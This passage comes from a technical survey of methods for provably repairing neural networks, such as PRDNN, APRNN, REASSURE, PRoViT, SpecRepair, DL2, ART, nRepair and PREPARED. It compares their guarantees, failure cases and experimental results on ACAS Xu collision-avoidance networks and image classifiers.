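The ACAS Xu test used N₂,₉, which violates property 8. That property covers a five-dimensional region, so the researchers repaired ten random slices that contain violations, with more than 150,000 corners in all. Editing the last layer took 21 seconds and fixed 5,176 of 5,466 violations outside the repair set. The edited network also stayed correct on all 5,466 inputs in a comparison sample where the original had been correct. Fine-tuning had not finished after 78 minutes. It made the network wrong on 650 of the inputs in the comparison sample, and it raised the number of errors on its own sampled repair points from 3 to 181.

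PRDNN clearly did better here, but its guarantee covers only ten flat slices, which have no volume in the five-dimensional region. The repaired network still fails property 8, with 290 violations remaining.

### Choosing an alternative in advance

Property 8 allows either "clear of conflict" or "weak left" to rank first. A linear program cannot express this "or", so at each corner Sotoudeh and Thakur required whichever of the two scored higher in the original network to rank first. They state that a network that meets this stricter requirement also satisfies property 8. This is true at the corners, but it extends to the inside of a linear region only if all the region's corners require the same advisory, because the average of two outputs that satisfy property 8 may violate it. A safe procedure would split any linear region in which the two scores cross, then choose one advisory for each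 region.

Choosing in advance can also rule out a repair that exists. Consider a hidden neuron with value h and the scores

y₀ = 2, y₁ = h, y₂ = 1 − h,

where class 0 must not rank first. The only permitted edit adds δ to the neuron's bias. At one faulty input h is 0.6, and at another it is 0.4. Class 1 is the better alternative at the first input and class 2 at the second, so the rule demands 0.6 + δ > 2 and 1 − (0.4 + δ) > 2. The first inequality requires δ > 1.4 and the second requires δ < −1.4, so the program reports that no repair exists. But choosing class 1 at both inputs works for any δ above 1.6.

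PRDNN found no solution for N₂,₉ in any layer except the last. These failures mean only that changing one of the other layers cannot satisfy the stricter version of property 8. It might still satisfy property 8 itself. Changing the last layer can always satisfy the stricter version, apart from ties, because adding the same large number to the biases of "clear of conflict" and "weak left" raises both above the other three advisories without changing which of the two is higher.

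Majd and colleagues leave the choice to the solver. Their method, NNRepLayer, describes each ReLU with a variable that must be 0 or 1, as verifiers based on integer programming do, and it accepts postconditions joined by "or". It minimises both the error on the training data and the change in the weights. Solving the resulting program can take exponential time, and the guarantee covers only the inputs included in the program. The researchers used 150 inputs to repair a prosthetic ankle controller with three hidden layers of 32 neurons.

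### Adding a patch

Fu and Li's method, REASSURE, keeps every existing weight and adds a small network that changes the output only in and around the faulty linear region. A linear program first finds a linear function p(x) that corrects the output throughout that region, with the smallest possible maximum size. A support network g(x) then confines the correction. It returns 1 inside the region and falls to 0 within a narrow band outside it, whose width the user controls. The repaired network computes

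f(x) + ReLU(p(x) + K(g(x) − 1)) − ReLU(−p(x) + K(g(x) − 1)),

where K is at least as large as any value of p. Inside the region, g is 1 and the two added terms reduce to p(x). Beyond the band, g is 0 and both terms vanish. The function stays continuous, and distant inputs keep their original outputs.

The paper's running example is ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) on the unit square, where the output must lie between 0 and 2. When both ReLUs are active, the output is 3x₁ + x₂ − 1, which reaches 3 at (1, 1). Subtracting a third of this expression scales the output down to the allowed range. The patch printed in the paper, −(x₁ + x₂)/2, also lowers the maximum to 2, but it takes the output to −0.3 at (0.2, 0.4), below the lower limit. That patch violates the constraints of the linear program as stated, so the error is in the illustration and doesn't affect the method.

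Fu and Li call REASSURE sound and complete, but Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023) dispute this in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*. They agree that REASSURE can always repair a single input. But if two inputs in the same linear region have conflicting requirements, the tool returns an incorrect network instead of reporting failure. If two input regions with different requirements overlap the same linear region, the tool adds both patches there, and their sum may satisfy neither requirement. Adjacent linear regions can cause the same problem, because both support networks return 1 on the shared border.

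Each patch is also large. For a digit classifier with 89,610 parameters, Tao and colleagues calculate that every repaired linear region adds another 164,851. Repairing 500 linear regions of a deeper classifier increased its size from about 150,000 parameters to 318 million, and it then took a minute to process one image.

### Keeping the architecture

Tao and colleagues' method, APRNN, returns an ordinary network of the same shape with different weights. It edits the weights of one layer and the biases of that layer and all later ones, so no unknowns are multiplied together. To keep the ReLUs from flipping, it adds constraints to the linear program that require a non-negative input to each neuron that should stay active and a negative input to each one that should stay inactive.

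In the PRDNN example, this means requiring the second neuron to stay off at x = 0.5. If the same three hidden-layer parameters may change, the smallest total change is 1.9 instead of about 1.73. The second neuron becomes ReLU(2.2x − 1.1), which switches on at x = 0.5, the earliest point the constraint allows. Both outputs meet their targets, and the function has no jump.

The extra constraints can exclude every solution even when a repair exists, so APRNN is sound but incomplete. It takes the required states from a reference input, and the user can try another reference if the first attempt fails.

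To repair a region, APRNN requires all its corners to have the same ReLU states, so that the whole region lies in one linear region of the new network. One of the paper's examples requires an output between 0 and 0.4 for x from 1.5 to 3. Correcting only the two endpoints gives outputs of 0.35 and 0.4, but the function bends at x = 2 and reaches 0.53 there. APRNN first changes the hidden layer to move the bend to x = 3. It then edits the output layer so that the new function is a straight line from 0.1 to 0.4 over the interval.

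This avoids listing linear regions, but it still requires the corners of the input region, and a box in d dimensions has 2ᵈ of them. ACAS Xu has five inputs, so each box has 32 corners. An image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, so a box that lets all of them vary has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, about 10²³⁶. When Tao and colleagues let only some pixels vary, their method took 3.7 hours for 16 pixels (65,536 corners). Later methods for whole regions use computed bounds instead of corners. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) uses such bounds for fairness repair.

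A region in many dimensions is practical to repair if it has few corners. In another test, each region consisted of all blends of seven rotated copies of a foggy "8". APRNN repaired five such regions in 59 seconds without losing accuracy on clean digits. Blending two rotated images does not produce the image at an angle between them, so the guarantee does not cover intermediate angles, but accuracy on those angles still rose from 36% to 99%.

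### ACAS Xu and image tests

Tao and colleagues returned to N₂,₉ with all five properties that apply to it (1 to 4 and 8). They first used APRNN to repair 24 small boxes that contained violations, also requiring a single advisory throughout each box, which took 56 seconds. The repaired network satisfied the properties at all 169,625 violating inputs they had set aside. But it violated them at 0.6% of about 284 million inputs where the original had complied, or roughly 1.7 million new violations. PRDNN cannot repair five-dimensional boxes, so they gave it 1,368 sample points instead. It took 848 seconds, fixed 92.6% of the violations and introduced violations at 0.45% of the compliant inputs.

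A second experiment covered the whole precondition of every property. The researchers divided these regions into boxes and each box into 120 simplices, the five-dimensional counterparts of triangles, which made 27,600 simplices in total. After 102 seconds, APRNN returned a network that provably satisfies all five properties. This is a far stronger result than PRDNN's ten slices. However, the description of the experiment doesn't include how often the network's advice changed, and forcing a network to be linear on each of 27,600 pieces could change it considerably. APRNN also accepts only conjunctions as postconditions, so someone has to replace "not first" and "not last" with stricter requirements before running it.

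The same researchers compared the methods on 100 images of foggy digits, using three classifiers of different sizes. All three methods corrected the classification of all 100 images.

| Network | Method | Accuracy lost on clean digits (points) | Accuracy gained on other foggy digits (points) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 100 | APRNN | 1.28 | 31.53 | 5 s |
| | PRDNN | 2.13 | 23.34 | 187 s |
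| | REASSURE | 0 | 0 | 490 s |
| 9 × 100 | APRNN | 2.72 | 19.13 | 92 s |
| | PRDNN | 9.55 | 9.18 | 11 s |
| | REASSURE | 0 | 0 | 1,503 s |
| 9 × 200 | APRNN | 1.38 | 24.69 | 372 s |
| | PRDNN | 3.92 | 6.55 | 15 s |
| | REASSURE | 0 | 0 | 15,356 s |

REASSURE's zeros follow from its design, since a patch affects only one linear region and its immediate surroundings. A table that stored the 100 images with their correct classes had the same effect in under a second. This makes REASSURE hard to justify for isolated images, since its main advantage is that it avoids distant side effects, and a table does that with less computation.

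This comparison comes from the APRNN paper, and Thakur worked on both APRNN and PRDNN, so it is not an independent test. On two large photograph classifiers, ResNet152 and VGG19, APRNN corrected the classification of 50 images at a time in 32 to 61 minutes, lowering accuracy by at most 1.33 points, while PRDNN ran out of memory. APRNN did much worse on digit classifiers with curved activation functions, where it has to push neurons into the nearly straight parts of the curve. Correcting 100 images lowered accuracy by 25 points with one such function and 42 with another.

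### Vision transformers

Transformers contain operations that APRNN cannot handle, but their last layer is usually linear, so Nawas, Tao and Thakur repair only that layer in *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers*. Their method, PRoViT, gives the same guarantee as the hand calculation above, for listed images only.

The ordinary linear program becomes difficult to solve when the last layer is large. ViT-B/16, one of the paper's networks, has 768 features and 1,000 classes, so its last layer has 769,000 weights and biases. The program treats all of them as unknowns and compares the correct class with the other 999 for every image. PRoViT edits only the rows of classes that occur in the repair set. It requires the correct class to score higher than the other edited classes and higher than the highest score the original network gave any class. The remaining scores do not change, so the correct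 class ranks first. In the hand calculation, this means raising the second row's score above 3, and adding 0.55 to one weight is still the smallest change that works. The condition can be stricter than necessary, because it does not let a repair succeed by lowering a wrong class's score.

For 700 images, PRoViT took 261 seconds. The ordinary program took 28,115 seconds and ran out of memory on larger sets. On a larger transformer, ViT-L/32, PRoViT corrected 10,000 weather-damaged photographs from 20 classes in 52 minutes. Accuracy on the standard test images fell by 0.02 points, and accuracy on other damaged photographs of the same classes rose by 32 points.

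With 2,000 photographs from four classes, PRoViT lowered the network's accuracy by 0.01 points, whereas fine-tuning every layer lowered it by 76.8 points from 77. Fine-tuning may be an unfairly weak baseline here, because the network was trained on only four of its 1,000 classes until it got every image right, and nothing in that training rewarded predicting the other classes. Training on a mixture of old and new images might have preserved much more accuracy.

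Nawas and colleagues also offer a version that briefly fine-tunes the last layer before solving the linear program. On the 10,000 photographs, this version raised the gain on similar images to 38 points and the loss to 0.74.

The side effects were larger on older designs. With the same 2,000 photographs, the linear program lowered VGG19's accuracy by about 1 point and ResNet152's by more than 11. Nawas and colleagues leave the reason for this difference to future work. All these image tests required only that the correct class rank first, so they do not show the side effects of enforcing a rule about the rest of the ranking.

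## Repair and training guided by counterexamples

Linear programs need a finite list of inputs to constrain. To repair a whole region, PRDNN and APRNN take that list from corners, which are often too numerous. Counterexample-guided repair builds the list as it goes along, using the network's remaining failures:

1. Run a verifier on the network. If it proves the property, stop.
2. Otherwise, add the counterexample it finds to a list.
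3. Change the weights so that the network satisfies the postcondition at every input on the list and still does its task well.
4. Return to step 1.

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, write the underlying problem as

minimise J(θ) subject to: s(f_θ(x)) ≥ 0 for every x that satisfies P.

J is the quantity the repair minimizes, such as the training error or the change in the weights. The satisfaction function s turns an output vector into a number that is negative exactly when the output violates the postcondition. The full problem has infinitely many constraints, one per input, and step 3 solves it with only the constraints collected so far. If step 3 finds a global minimum and the resulting weights pass verification, they are also optimal for the full problem, because leaving out constraints cannot raise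 the minimum of J. Ordinary training does not ensure that step 3 finds a global minimum.

The loop can change every layer at once and never has to list corners, but it may not finish.

### Turning a postcondition into a penalty

Step 3 is usually ordinary training with an added penalty for violations. The satisfaction function comes from the conversion described earlier, with the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or". For "class 0 is not first", the function and the penalty are

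s(y) = max(y₁, y₂, y₃, y₄) − y₀

penalty = max(0, −s(y)) = max(0, y₀ − max(y₁, y₂, y₃, y₄)).

*SpecRepair* (Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues, 2021) uses this penalty. It gives the same formula for property 2 because the original ACAS Xu networks assign lower scores to better advisories, so an advisory whose score is never the highest is never ranked last.

*DL2* (Fischer, Balunović and colleagues, 2019) translates the connectives differently. A comparison yᵢ ≤ yⱼ has the penalty max(0, yᵢ − yⱼ), "and" adds the penalties, and "or" multiplies them. Because penalties are never negative, a sum is zero only if every term is zero, and a product is zero if any factor is, so the total is zero exactly when the constraint holds. For each comparison, ART measures the distance from the output to the nearest output that satisfies it, then takes the largest distance for "and" and the smallest for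 "or". The last column applies each penalty to the earlier output [900, 100, 300, 140, 500], where "clear of conflict" wrongly ranks first.

| Method | "and" | "or" | Penalty for "class 0 is not first", ignoring ties | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecRepair | largest | smallest | max(0, y₀ − max(y₁, …, y₄)) | 400 |
| ART | largest | smallest | max(0, y₀ − max(y₁, …, y₄)) / √2 | 283 |
| DL2 | sum | product | product of max(0, y₀ − yⱼ) over the four turns | 1.5 × 10¹¹ |

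All three penalties are zero for the same outputs, but they push training in different directions. The first two lower the score for clear of conflict and raise the score for strong right, the highest-scoring turn, with no direct effect on the other turns. Like the self-correcting layer, they favour the network's second choice. The product in DL2 raises the scores of all four turns, most strongly the one closest to clear of conflict.

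DL2's product is also more sensitive to the scale of the scores. If every score were ten times larger, SpecRepair's penalty would grow tenfold and DL2's ten-thousandfold. The product also becomes very flat close to compliance. If the "clear of conflict" score exceeds each turn's score by 0.1, the product's slope with respect to each difference is only 0.001, compared with 1 for SpecRepair's penalty with respect to the smallest difference. For "and", DL2 has the advantage, because its sum penalizes every violated comparison, while SpecRepair's maximum penalizes only the worst. This could matter for the CIFAR-100 superclass rule, which has 475 comparisons.

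Flat penalties can stop training. Fischer and colleagues give an example from an earlier system, Probabilistic Soft Logic, which represents "x₀ and x₁ both equal 1" by max(x₀ + x₁ − 1, 0). This expression is flat around (0.2, 0.2), so gradient descent cannot move from there. DL2 instead uses |x₀ − 1| + |x₁ − 1|, which decreases as either value approaches 1.

Ties need separate treatment, because a penalty of zero in SpecRepair or ART allows y₀ to equal the highest turn output. DL2 adds a fixed penalty when the two sides of a strict comparison are equal, but this has no slope either. Requiring s(y) to exceed a small margin avoids the problem.

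### Two ways to train with penalties

In each training step, DL2 takes a batch of training inputs and searches for a violation near each one using projected gradient descent. This method moves the input in the direction that makes the violation worse and returns it to the permitted region whenever it leaves. DL2 then updates the weights to reduce the average penalty at the inputs it found.

The method alone gives no guarantee, because the search can miss counterexamples and the average penalty can be low even when some penalties are large. But its constraint language can express much more than the order of scores. For example, one CIFAR-100 constraint requires the total probability of the people classes, such as "baby", "boy" and "woman", to be either very small or very large. The language can also express relational properties, such as a limit on how fast the output changes between two inputs.

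SpecRepair keeps a list of counterexamples x₁, …, x_v and ends with a proof. A general-purpose optimiser searches the precondition's box for the input with the lowest s. SpecRepair then trains the network to minimise

λ(θ) + μ₁·max(0, −s(f_θ(x₁))) + … + μ_v·max(0, −s(f_θ(x_v))),

where λ is the original training loss. Each weight μᵢ starts at 1 and doubles after any round of training that fails to remove its counterexample, so a stubborn violation eventually outweighs the loss of accuracy. When the optimiser finds no more counterexamples, the verifier ERAN checks the network. If ERAN finds one, training resumes. Because the optimiser handles most of the search, SpecRepair typically calls the slow verifier only once.

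### Using the verifier to find weights

A verifier normally holds a network's weights fixed and searches for an input that violates a property. In *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020) instead use a verifier to search for the smallest change to the weights that makes the network satisfy the property. They tested a prototype on repairing faults and on measuring how well watermarks, the hidden behaviours that identify a network's owner, resist modification.

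Boetius and colleagues credit this work with an early form of the counterexample loop. But Dong, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly*, point out that the method changes only the output layer and corrects the network at one concrete input. A proof about the new weights then does not cover the rest of the precondition's region. *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks* presents a follow-up tool, 3M-DNN, that can change several layers.

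### Separate repairs for separate regions

Dong and colleagues' tool, nRepair, repeatedly halves the precondition's region until a verifier proves the property on each piece or the piece cannot be split further. For each piece that still fails, it repairs a separate copy of the network, rather than looking for one set of weights that works everywhere.

To repair a copy, nRepair takes one counterexample and measures how strongly each neuron affects the violation. It picks the most influential neuron, replaces its output with a constant that reduces the violation, and runs the verifier on the piece again. It can repeat this with up to 5% of the neurons. At run time, a gate sends each input to the copy repaired for the piece that contains it, or to the original network if there is no such copy.

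The penalty that guides the repair is the softmax probability of the class that must not rank first. This probability never reaches zero, so it cannot show whether the property holds, and the guarantee comes from the verifier instead. With five classes, a probability below 0.2 means another class ranks higher, and one above 0.5 means none does, but values in between can occur in either case.

Dong and colleagues found 36 violations in the ACAS Xu networks: 34 of property 2, one of property 7 (on which Reluplex had timed out) and one of property 8. Two are in N₂,₉, so by this count 35 networks had a known violation. Each repair involved 2 to 22 pieces, and on average nRepair fixed 98.5% of them by changing about three neurons per piece. In four of the 36 cases, at least one piece was not repaired, so those properties are still unproved. Dong and colleagues suggest raising an alarm when an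 input falls in such a piece.

A further test used inputs sampled from each property's region where the original network had complied. The repaired system picked the same advisory as the original for 97.5% of them. The changes to the other 2.5% are side effects of the repair, since those outputs needed no correction.

In image classifiers, the gates confine the accuracy lost through a repair to the repaired copy's own piece. When the researchers used a repaired copy on all test images instead, the largest digit classifier kept 66% of its original accuracy, and the largest classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, kept 60%. Even with the gates, the system's output can jump at the edge of a piece.

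### SpecRepair's experiments

Bauer-Marquart and colleagues compared four methods on 36 ACAS Xu repairs, with a limit of three hours each. In 33 cases the network violated property 2. The other three concerned property 7, property 8, and five properties at once on N₂,₉. ERAN checked every finished network, including those trained with DL2. "Accuracy" again means agreement with the original network on random inputs.

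| Method | Proved safe | Still unsafe | Verifier undecided | Timed out | Median accuracy | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecRepair | 28 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 99.5% | 573 s |
| nRepair | 29 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 87.6% | 10 s |
| DL2 | 3 | 33 | 0 | 0 | 93.4% | 10,841 s |
| Goldberger and colleagues | 0 | 0 | 0 | all | – | 10,832 s |

All successful repairs were for property 2, and no method solved any of the other three cases. The test therefore shows that SpecRepair can correct a network that ranks "clear of conflict" last, but not that it can correct one that ranks the wrong advisory first.

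nRepair's low accuracy is surprising. Property 2 covers very little of the input space, and the gates should leave the network unchanged elsewhere, so a random sample should hardly register the repair. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues may have run the modified copies on all inputs, which would put nRepair at an unfair disadvantage.

The scores changed by an average of 0.1 with SpecRepair and 1,996 with nRepair. Changes as large as nRepair's could alter the averaged decision of ACAS Xu even where the network's first choice stays the same. SpecRepair has an advantage on this measure because its training loss includes the original scores.

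In each of 100 cases, the task was to make a handwritten-digit classifier with 97.8% accuracy robust around one image, with every pixel free to change by up to 0.03. SpecRepair succeeded in all 100 cases, with a median accuracy of 96.0% after repair. nRepair succeeded in 84 cases, with a median accuracy of 97.3%, and DL2 succeeded in 10, with a median accuracy of 91.9%. SpecRepair also repaired ten images at once in all ten attempts and 25 at once in three of four attempts, lowering accuracy to about 93%. nRepair failed in every attempt to repair several images at once.

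On CIFAR-10, DL2 succeeded in all 100 cases and SpecRepair in 88, but DL2 took about six times as long and had a lower median accuracy (61.8% against 69.6%). Both accuracies exceed the 58.6% reported for the original network, presumably because the extra training improved the classifier in general.

### Training on whole regions

*ART* (Abstraction Refinement-guided Training; Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) penalises the output bounds computed for a region of inputs instead of individual counterexamples. It calculates a set that contains every output the network could produce for the region, and the loss is the largest penalty of any output in that set. A loss of zero proves that no input in the region can violate the property, so training and verification use the same calculation.

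One of their examples is a network that decides whether a car should report an object or ignore it. Its inputs are the object's approach speed v and its angle θ, and it computes

p = ReLU(v + 0.5θ) and q = ReLU(v − θ)

report = p − q and ignore = 0.5p + q.

"Report" must score higher than "ignore" whenever v is between 0 and 5 and θ is between 0.5 and 2.5. Interval bounds put the score for "report" between −4.25 and 6.25 and the score for "ignore" between 0.125 and 7.625, so "ignore" could lead by up to 11.875. The true maximum lead is 6.375, at v = 5 and θ = 0.5. Almost half the computed violation therefore comes from the looseness of the bounds, and training against it would change the weights more than necessary.

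ART reduces this error by splitting the region. Halving both input ranges gives four parts, with computed leads from 3.125 to 9.125. Even without splitting, bounding the difference of the scores directly would lower 11.875 to 8.875. In each iteration, ART changes the weights to reduce the loss summed over all the parts plus the ordinary training loss, then halves the parts with the largest losses. In the example, the loss reached zero after 11 iterations, with the region split into 76 parts. The experiments use DeepPoly bounds, which are tighter, instead of intervals.

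For ACAS Xu, Lin and colleagues trained on 10,000 random inputs labelled by each original network and tested on 5,000 more.

| Networks | Splitting during training | Proved safe | Mean accuracy | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 reported as unsafe | yes | 100% | 96.10% | 90.38% |
| | no | 94.44% | 94.45% | 87.88% |
| 9 reported as safe | yes | 100% | 96.25% | 93.82% |
| | no | 88.89% | 94.29% | 86.32% |

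Splitting improved both safety and accuracy and raised the average training time only from 58 to 69 seconds. The accuracies Leino and colleagues reported for ART nearly match those of ART without splitting, so their comparison may understate ART's performance.

In the collision-detection test, ART proved 481 constraints with splitting but 420 without it, and accuracy was about ten points lower without splitting. Even with splitting, the total loss never reached zero. ART can get stuck like any other training method, and its proof covers only the parts where the loss is zero.

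Lin and colleagues also trained eight ACAS Xu networks on counterexamples from a verifier. They stopped training after 20 epochs (passes through the training data) without further progress. Most of the networks still violated their properties, and accuracy often fell. They conclude that counterexamples don't guide training well, but SpecRepair's 28 successes suggest that this conclusion is too broad. SpecRepair keeps searching for new counterexamples and doubles the penalty on any that persist, and it had up to three hours per network.

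### Whether the loop ends

Each pass through the loop removes the known counterexamples, but the new weights may create others. Boetius and colleagues prove that the loop ends if s(f(x)) is linear in x and the precondition defines a polytope. A linear function over a polytope has its minimum at a corner, so a verifier that returns the worst counterexample always returns a corner. It never returns a corner already on the list, because the repaired network satisfies the property there. A box with five inputs has 32 corners, so the list can have at most 32 entries. The same argument works for a single ReLU neuron on a box, because its output only rises or only falls as any one input increases.

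The proof assumes that the verifier returns the worst counterexample. For example, if the one-parameter model f(x) = θ − x must be non-negative for all x between 0 and 1, with θ as close to zero as possible, the answer is θ = 1. Starting from θ = 0, the worst counterexample is x = 1, and removing it solves the problem in one step. But a verifier that stops at the first counterexample it finds could return 1/6, then 1/4, 3/10, 1/3 and so on, and the smallest sufficient change each time sets θ equal to the counterexample. These values approach ½ but never reach it, so the loop runs forever with θ below ½.

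The repair loop can run forever if the inputs are unbounded, even when it always uses the worst counterexamples. Boetius and colleagues show this with a small ReLU network that has one adjustable parameter, θ. Any θ up to 1 satisfies the property for every input, but larger values give a lower J. At any single counterexample x ≥ 0, a θ of at least x + 3 also satisfies the property, so the loop can choose such a value. The next counterexample is then larger, θ grows again, and both increase without limit.

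Most practical cases fall between these results. ACAS Xu and local robustness properties have bounded inputs, so the construction in which counterexamples diverge to infinity does not apply. The argument about corners also fails, because the worst counterexample for a ReLU network can lie anywhere inside the region and can move whenever the weights change. Boetius and colleagues leave open whether the loop always ends in these cases, even with the worst counterexamples.

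Their experiments suggest that stopping at the first counterexample does little harm in practice. They compared verifiers that stop there with verifiers that search for the worst counterexample on 234 repairs, including 34 of ACAS Xu networks and 50 of a digit classifier. On these two kinds of network, using the worst counterexamples usually led to fewer repair rounds, but finding them took so long that stopping early was usually faster overall. Starting with a quick gradient search and calling the verifier only when the search failed shortened the digit repairs considerably.

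Another experiment shows that the loop can fail even where the theory is favourable. The task was to repair linear models that predict where a record is stored in a database, keeping the prediction error within a limit. Each model has one input, so its constraints need checking only at the two ends of a range. Boetius and colleagues put the constraints at both ends into a single quadratic program, a problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. Solving it gives the best repair whenever one exists.

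| Method | Compliant models, error limit 100 | Compliant models, error limit 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Ouroboros (adds counterexamples to the training data) | 30% | 77% |
| SpecRepair | 58% | 94% |
| Quadratic program | 72% | 97% |

With the stricter limit, SpecRepair therefore missed a possible repair for at least 14% of the models, even though the theorem covers linear models. The theorem assumes that every round finds a minimum satisfying all the listed constraints, but SpecRepair uses training to approximate one.

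### Repairs that are only tested

Verification can take up most of the running time of repair methods that include a proof. Dong and colleagues spent 99.98% of their ACAS Xu repair time on it. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) therefore reports the time for repair and verification together. Other recent work saves this time by testing the repaired network on data instead.

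*Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces SHARPEN, a method of this kind. It targets small adversarial changes to images, unfair differences between groups, and backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden pattern, such as a few altered pixels, that makes a network choose the attacker's class.

SHARPEN first estimates how much each layer and neuron contributes to the wrong output, using an approximation to Shapley values, which divide a result among the factors that produced it. It then adjusts only the neurons with the highest estimated contributions. It chooses the adjustments with CMA-ES, a search algorithm that tries random changes, keeps the best, and learns which changes work well together. CMA-ES needs no gradients, so the method does not depend on a particular activation function.

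Sun and colleagues report that SHARPEN typically reduces accuracy by less than 2%. On a score that combines repair with accuracy, it beat the best competing method by up to 10.56% for backdoors, 5.78% for adversarial changes and 11.82% for fairness. In the backdoor example used to explain the method, however, SHARPEN finds the faulty neurons by comparing the network with a clean version of it, which a user could use instead of repairing the network.

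SHARPEN counts a repair as successful if the measured violation rate falls below a chosen threshold and accuracy stays within a chosen tolerance. Even if the measured rate is zero, the repaired network may still have violations. If none of 1,000 independent random test images causes a violation, one can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.3% for images drawn in the same way. This estimate does not apply to images chosen by an attacker.

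## Repairing weights over whole input regions

PRDNN and APRNN repair a region using its corners, whose number doubles with every extra input. A verifier doesn't need the corners, because it computes its bounds from only the lower and upper limits of each input. But it treats the weights as fixed, while repair depends on how the bounds change with the weights. ART handles this with gradient descent, which can get stuck before the bounds satisfy the property. Later methods combine bounds with solvers or with a search that splits the region.

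### Output bounds as functions of the weights

*Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (Tao and Thakur, 2024) introduced PREPARED, which treats a network's weights as variables and expresses its output bounds as linear inequalities in them. It then solves a single linear program to find the smallest weight change for which the bounds satisfy the postcondition.

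The basic step concerns one weight w and one input x between l and u. For a known w, the largest value of wx occurs at one end of the interval, at u if w is positive and at l if w is negative. The sign of w is unknown during the repair, but the upper bound is max(lw, uw) in either case. A linear program can express it with two inequalities,

v ≥ lw and v ≥ uw,

where v is a new variable that stands for the upper bound. Likewise, a lower bound must satisfy v′ ≤ lw and v′ ≤ uw. If x lies between −1 and 2 and the program tries w = −3, the inequalities require v ≥ 3 and v′ ≤ −6, which are the true limits of −3x. A neuron adds up such products and a bias. Within a box, the inputs vary independently, so adding the separate bounds gives the neuron's exact range.

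For a ReLU whose input has the upper bound z̄, the output's upper bound ȳ must satisfy

ȳ ≥ 0 and ȳ ≥ z̄,

which is again exact. A verifier's usual upper line, which joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, would not work here, since its slope depends on limits that nobody knows until the weights are chosen. The lower bound causes more trouble. Its true value is the larger of 0 and z̲, where z̲ is the lower bound of the ReLU's input. Allowing every value up to that maximum would take an "or", so PREPARED uses c·z̲ instead, with a constant c between 0 and 1 that the user fixes in advance.

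In the next layer, the input bounds are unknowns, and multiplying them by unknown weights would make the program non-linear. PREPARED therefore changes weights only in the first layer it edits. In later layers it keeps the original weights, whose signs are known, and changes only the biases. Layers before the first edited one stay unchanged, and an ordinary bounding tool computes a box that bounds their outputs. The size of the program depends only on the edited layers, so a user can repair a large network by editing its last few layers.

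To enforce yᵢ < yⱼ, the program requires the upper bound of yᵢ to lie below the lower bound of yⱼ. Any solution is sound, and for postconditions joined by "and" the program runs in polynomial time.

### What loose bounds cost

The two-neuron network from the discussion of verifiers illustrates the drawback of this approach. Its scores are y₀ = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) and y₁ = 0.4, for x between −1 and 1. Class 1 should have the higher score throughout this range, but y₀ reaches 0.5. If class 1 must lead by at least 0.1, lowering the output bias of y₀ by 0.2 would be enough.

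PREPARED's inequalities give y₀ an upper bound of 1, as interval bounds do. That bound has to fall to 0.3, so the smallest total change is 0.7. If the program makes this change in the output bias, class 1 leads by at least 0.6, far more than required. Dividing the input interval into 20 equal pieces, with a suitable c for each, would lower the necessary change to 0.3. PREPARED can handle many boxes at once, but each box adds variables and inequalities.

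Bounding the two scores separately also ignores how they vary together. For the earlier scores h and h + 1, with h between 0 and 10, the program has to cut the first score's weight from 1 to below 0.1 if only the output layer may change, even though the network needed no repair. The same problem can arise when a user asks for several properties at once and the network already satisfies some of them. When only the last layer changes, the difference between the scores is still linear in the weights, and bounding it directly would avoid the problem.

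The program can also fail when a repair exists. Suppose the last hidden layer has one neuron, whose value lies between 0 and 1 on region A and between 1.2 and 2 on region B. The network must output class 0 on A and class 1 on B, which an output layer can do by switching from class 0 to class 1 at 1.1. But if the computed range for A extends to 1.5, the output layer would have to assign both classes to a value of 1.3, and the program has no solution. Frozen weights and the fixed constants c can also rule out repairs, so an infeasible program does not prove that the property is unattainable.

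With a single region and a satisfiable conjunction of comparisons, however, the program can always find a repair by shifting the output biases until the ranges of the scores no longer overlap, unless the user limits the size of the changes. The harder question is how much of the network's other behaviour the repair preserves.

For postconditions with "or", Tao and Thakur switch to integer programming. The solver picks one alternative, which must hold for the whole region. For property 3, the same turn must beat "clear of conflict" at every input, so the repair cannot favour a left turn on one side of the region and a right turn on the other. However, this stricter requirement still holds after ACAS Xu's averaging if all the states lie in the region and use the same network, an advantage that Tao and Thakur do not mention.

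### PREPARED on competition networks and images

Tao and Thakur used 12 of the 15 benchmarks from the 2022 verification competition. For comparison, they built two counterexample loops, one that retrains with DL2 and one that edits with APRNN. Both loops call α,β-CROWN when they can no longer find counterexamples. Each method had 600 seconds to enforce one violated property, or an hour to enforce all of a network's properties together.

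| Problems | PREPARED | DL2 loop | APRNN loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, one property | 47 of 47 | 0 | 5 |
| Other networks, one property | 376 of 376 | 185 | 112 |
| ACAS Xu, all properties | 42 of 42 | 38 | 40 |
| Other networks, all properties | 20 of 24 | 7 | 8 |

PREPARED solved all 423 single-property problems, taking at most 45 seconds on each, while the loops solved 185 and 117. Of the 66 harder problems, PREPARED solved 62 and the loops solved 45 and 48. Three of PREPARED's four failures were on the networks that estimate how long an aircraft component will last.

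The loops' near-total failure on single properties in the ACAS Xu rows seems to reflect the time limit and the settings more than any inability to repair these networks. The loops did far better on the harder task, where they had six times as long and the DL2 loop also trained on larger batches.

Tao and Thakur did not measure accuracy on any of these networks, because the competition supplies no data for it. The program could change each parameter by up to 10, which is enough to allow large side effects. For ACAS Xu, they could have compared the old and new networks on random inputs, as Leino and colleagues did. The 423 successful repairs show that the method is fast and sound, but without such a test we can't tell whether the repaired networks are still useful.

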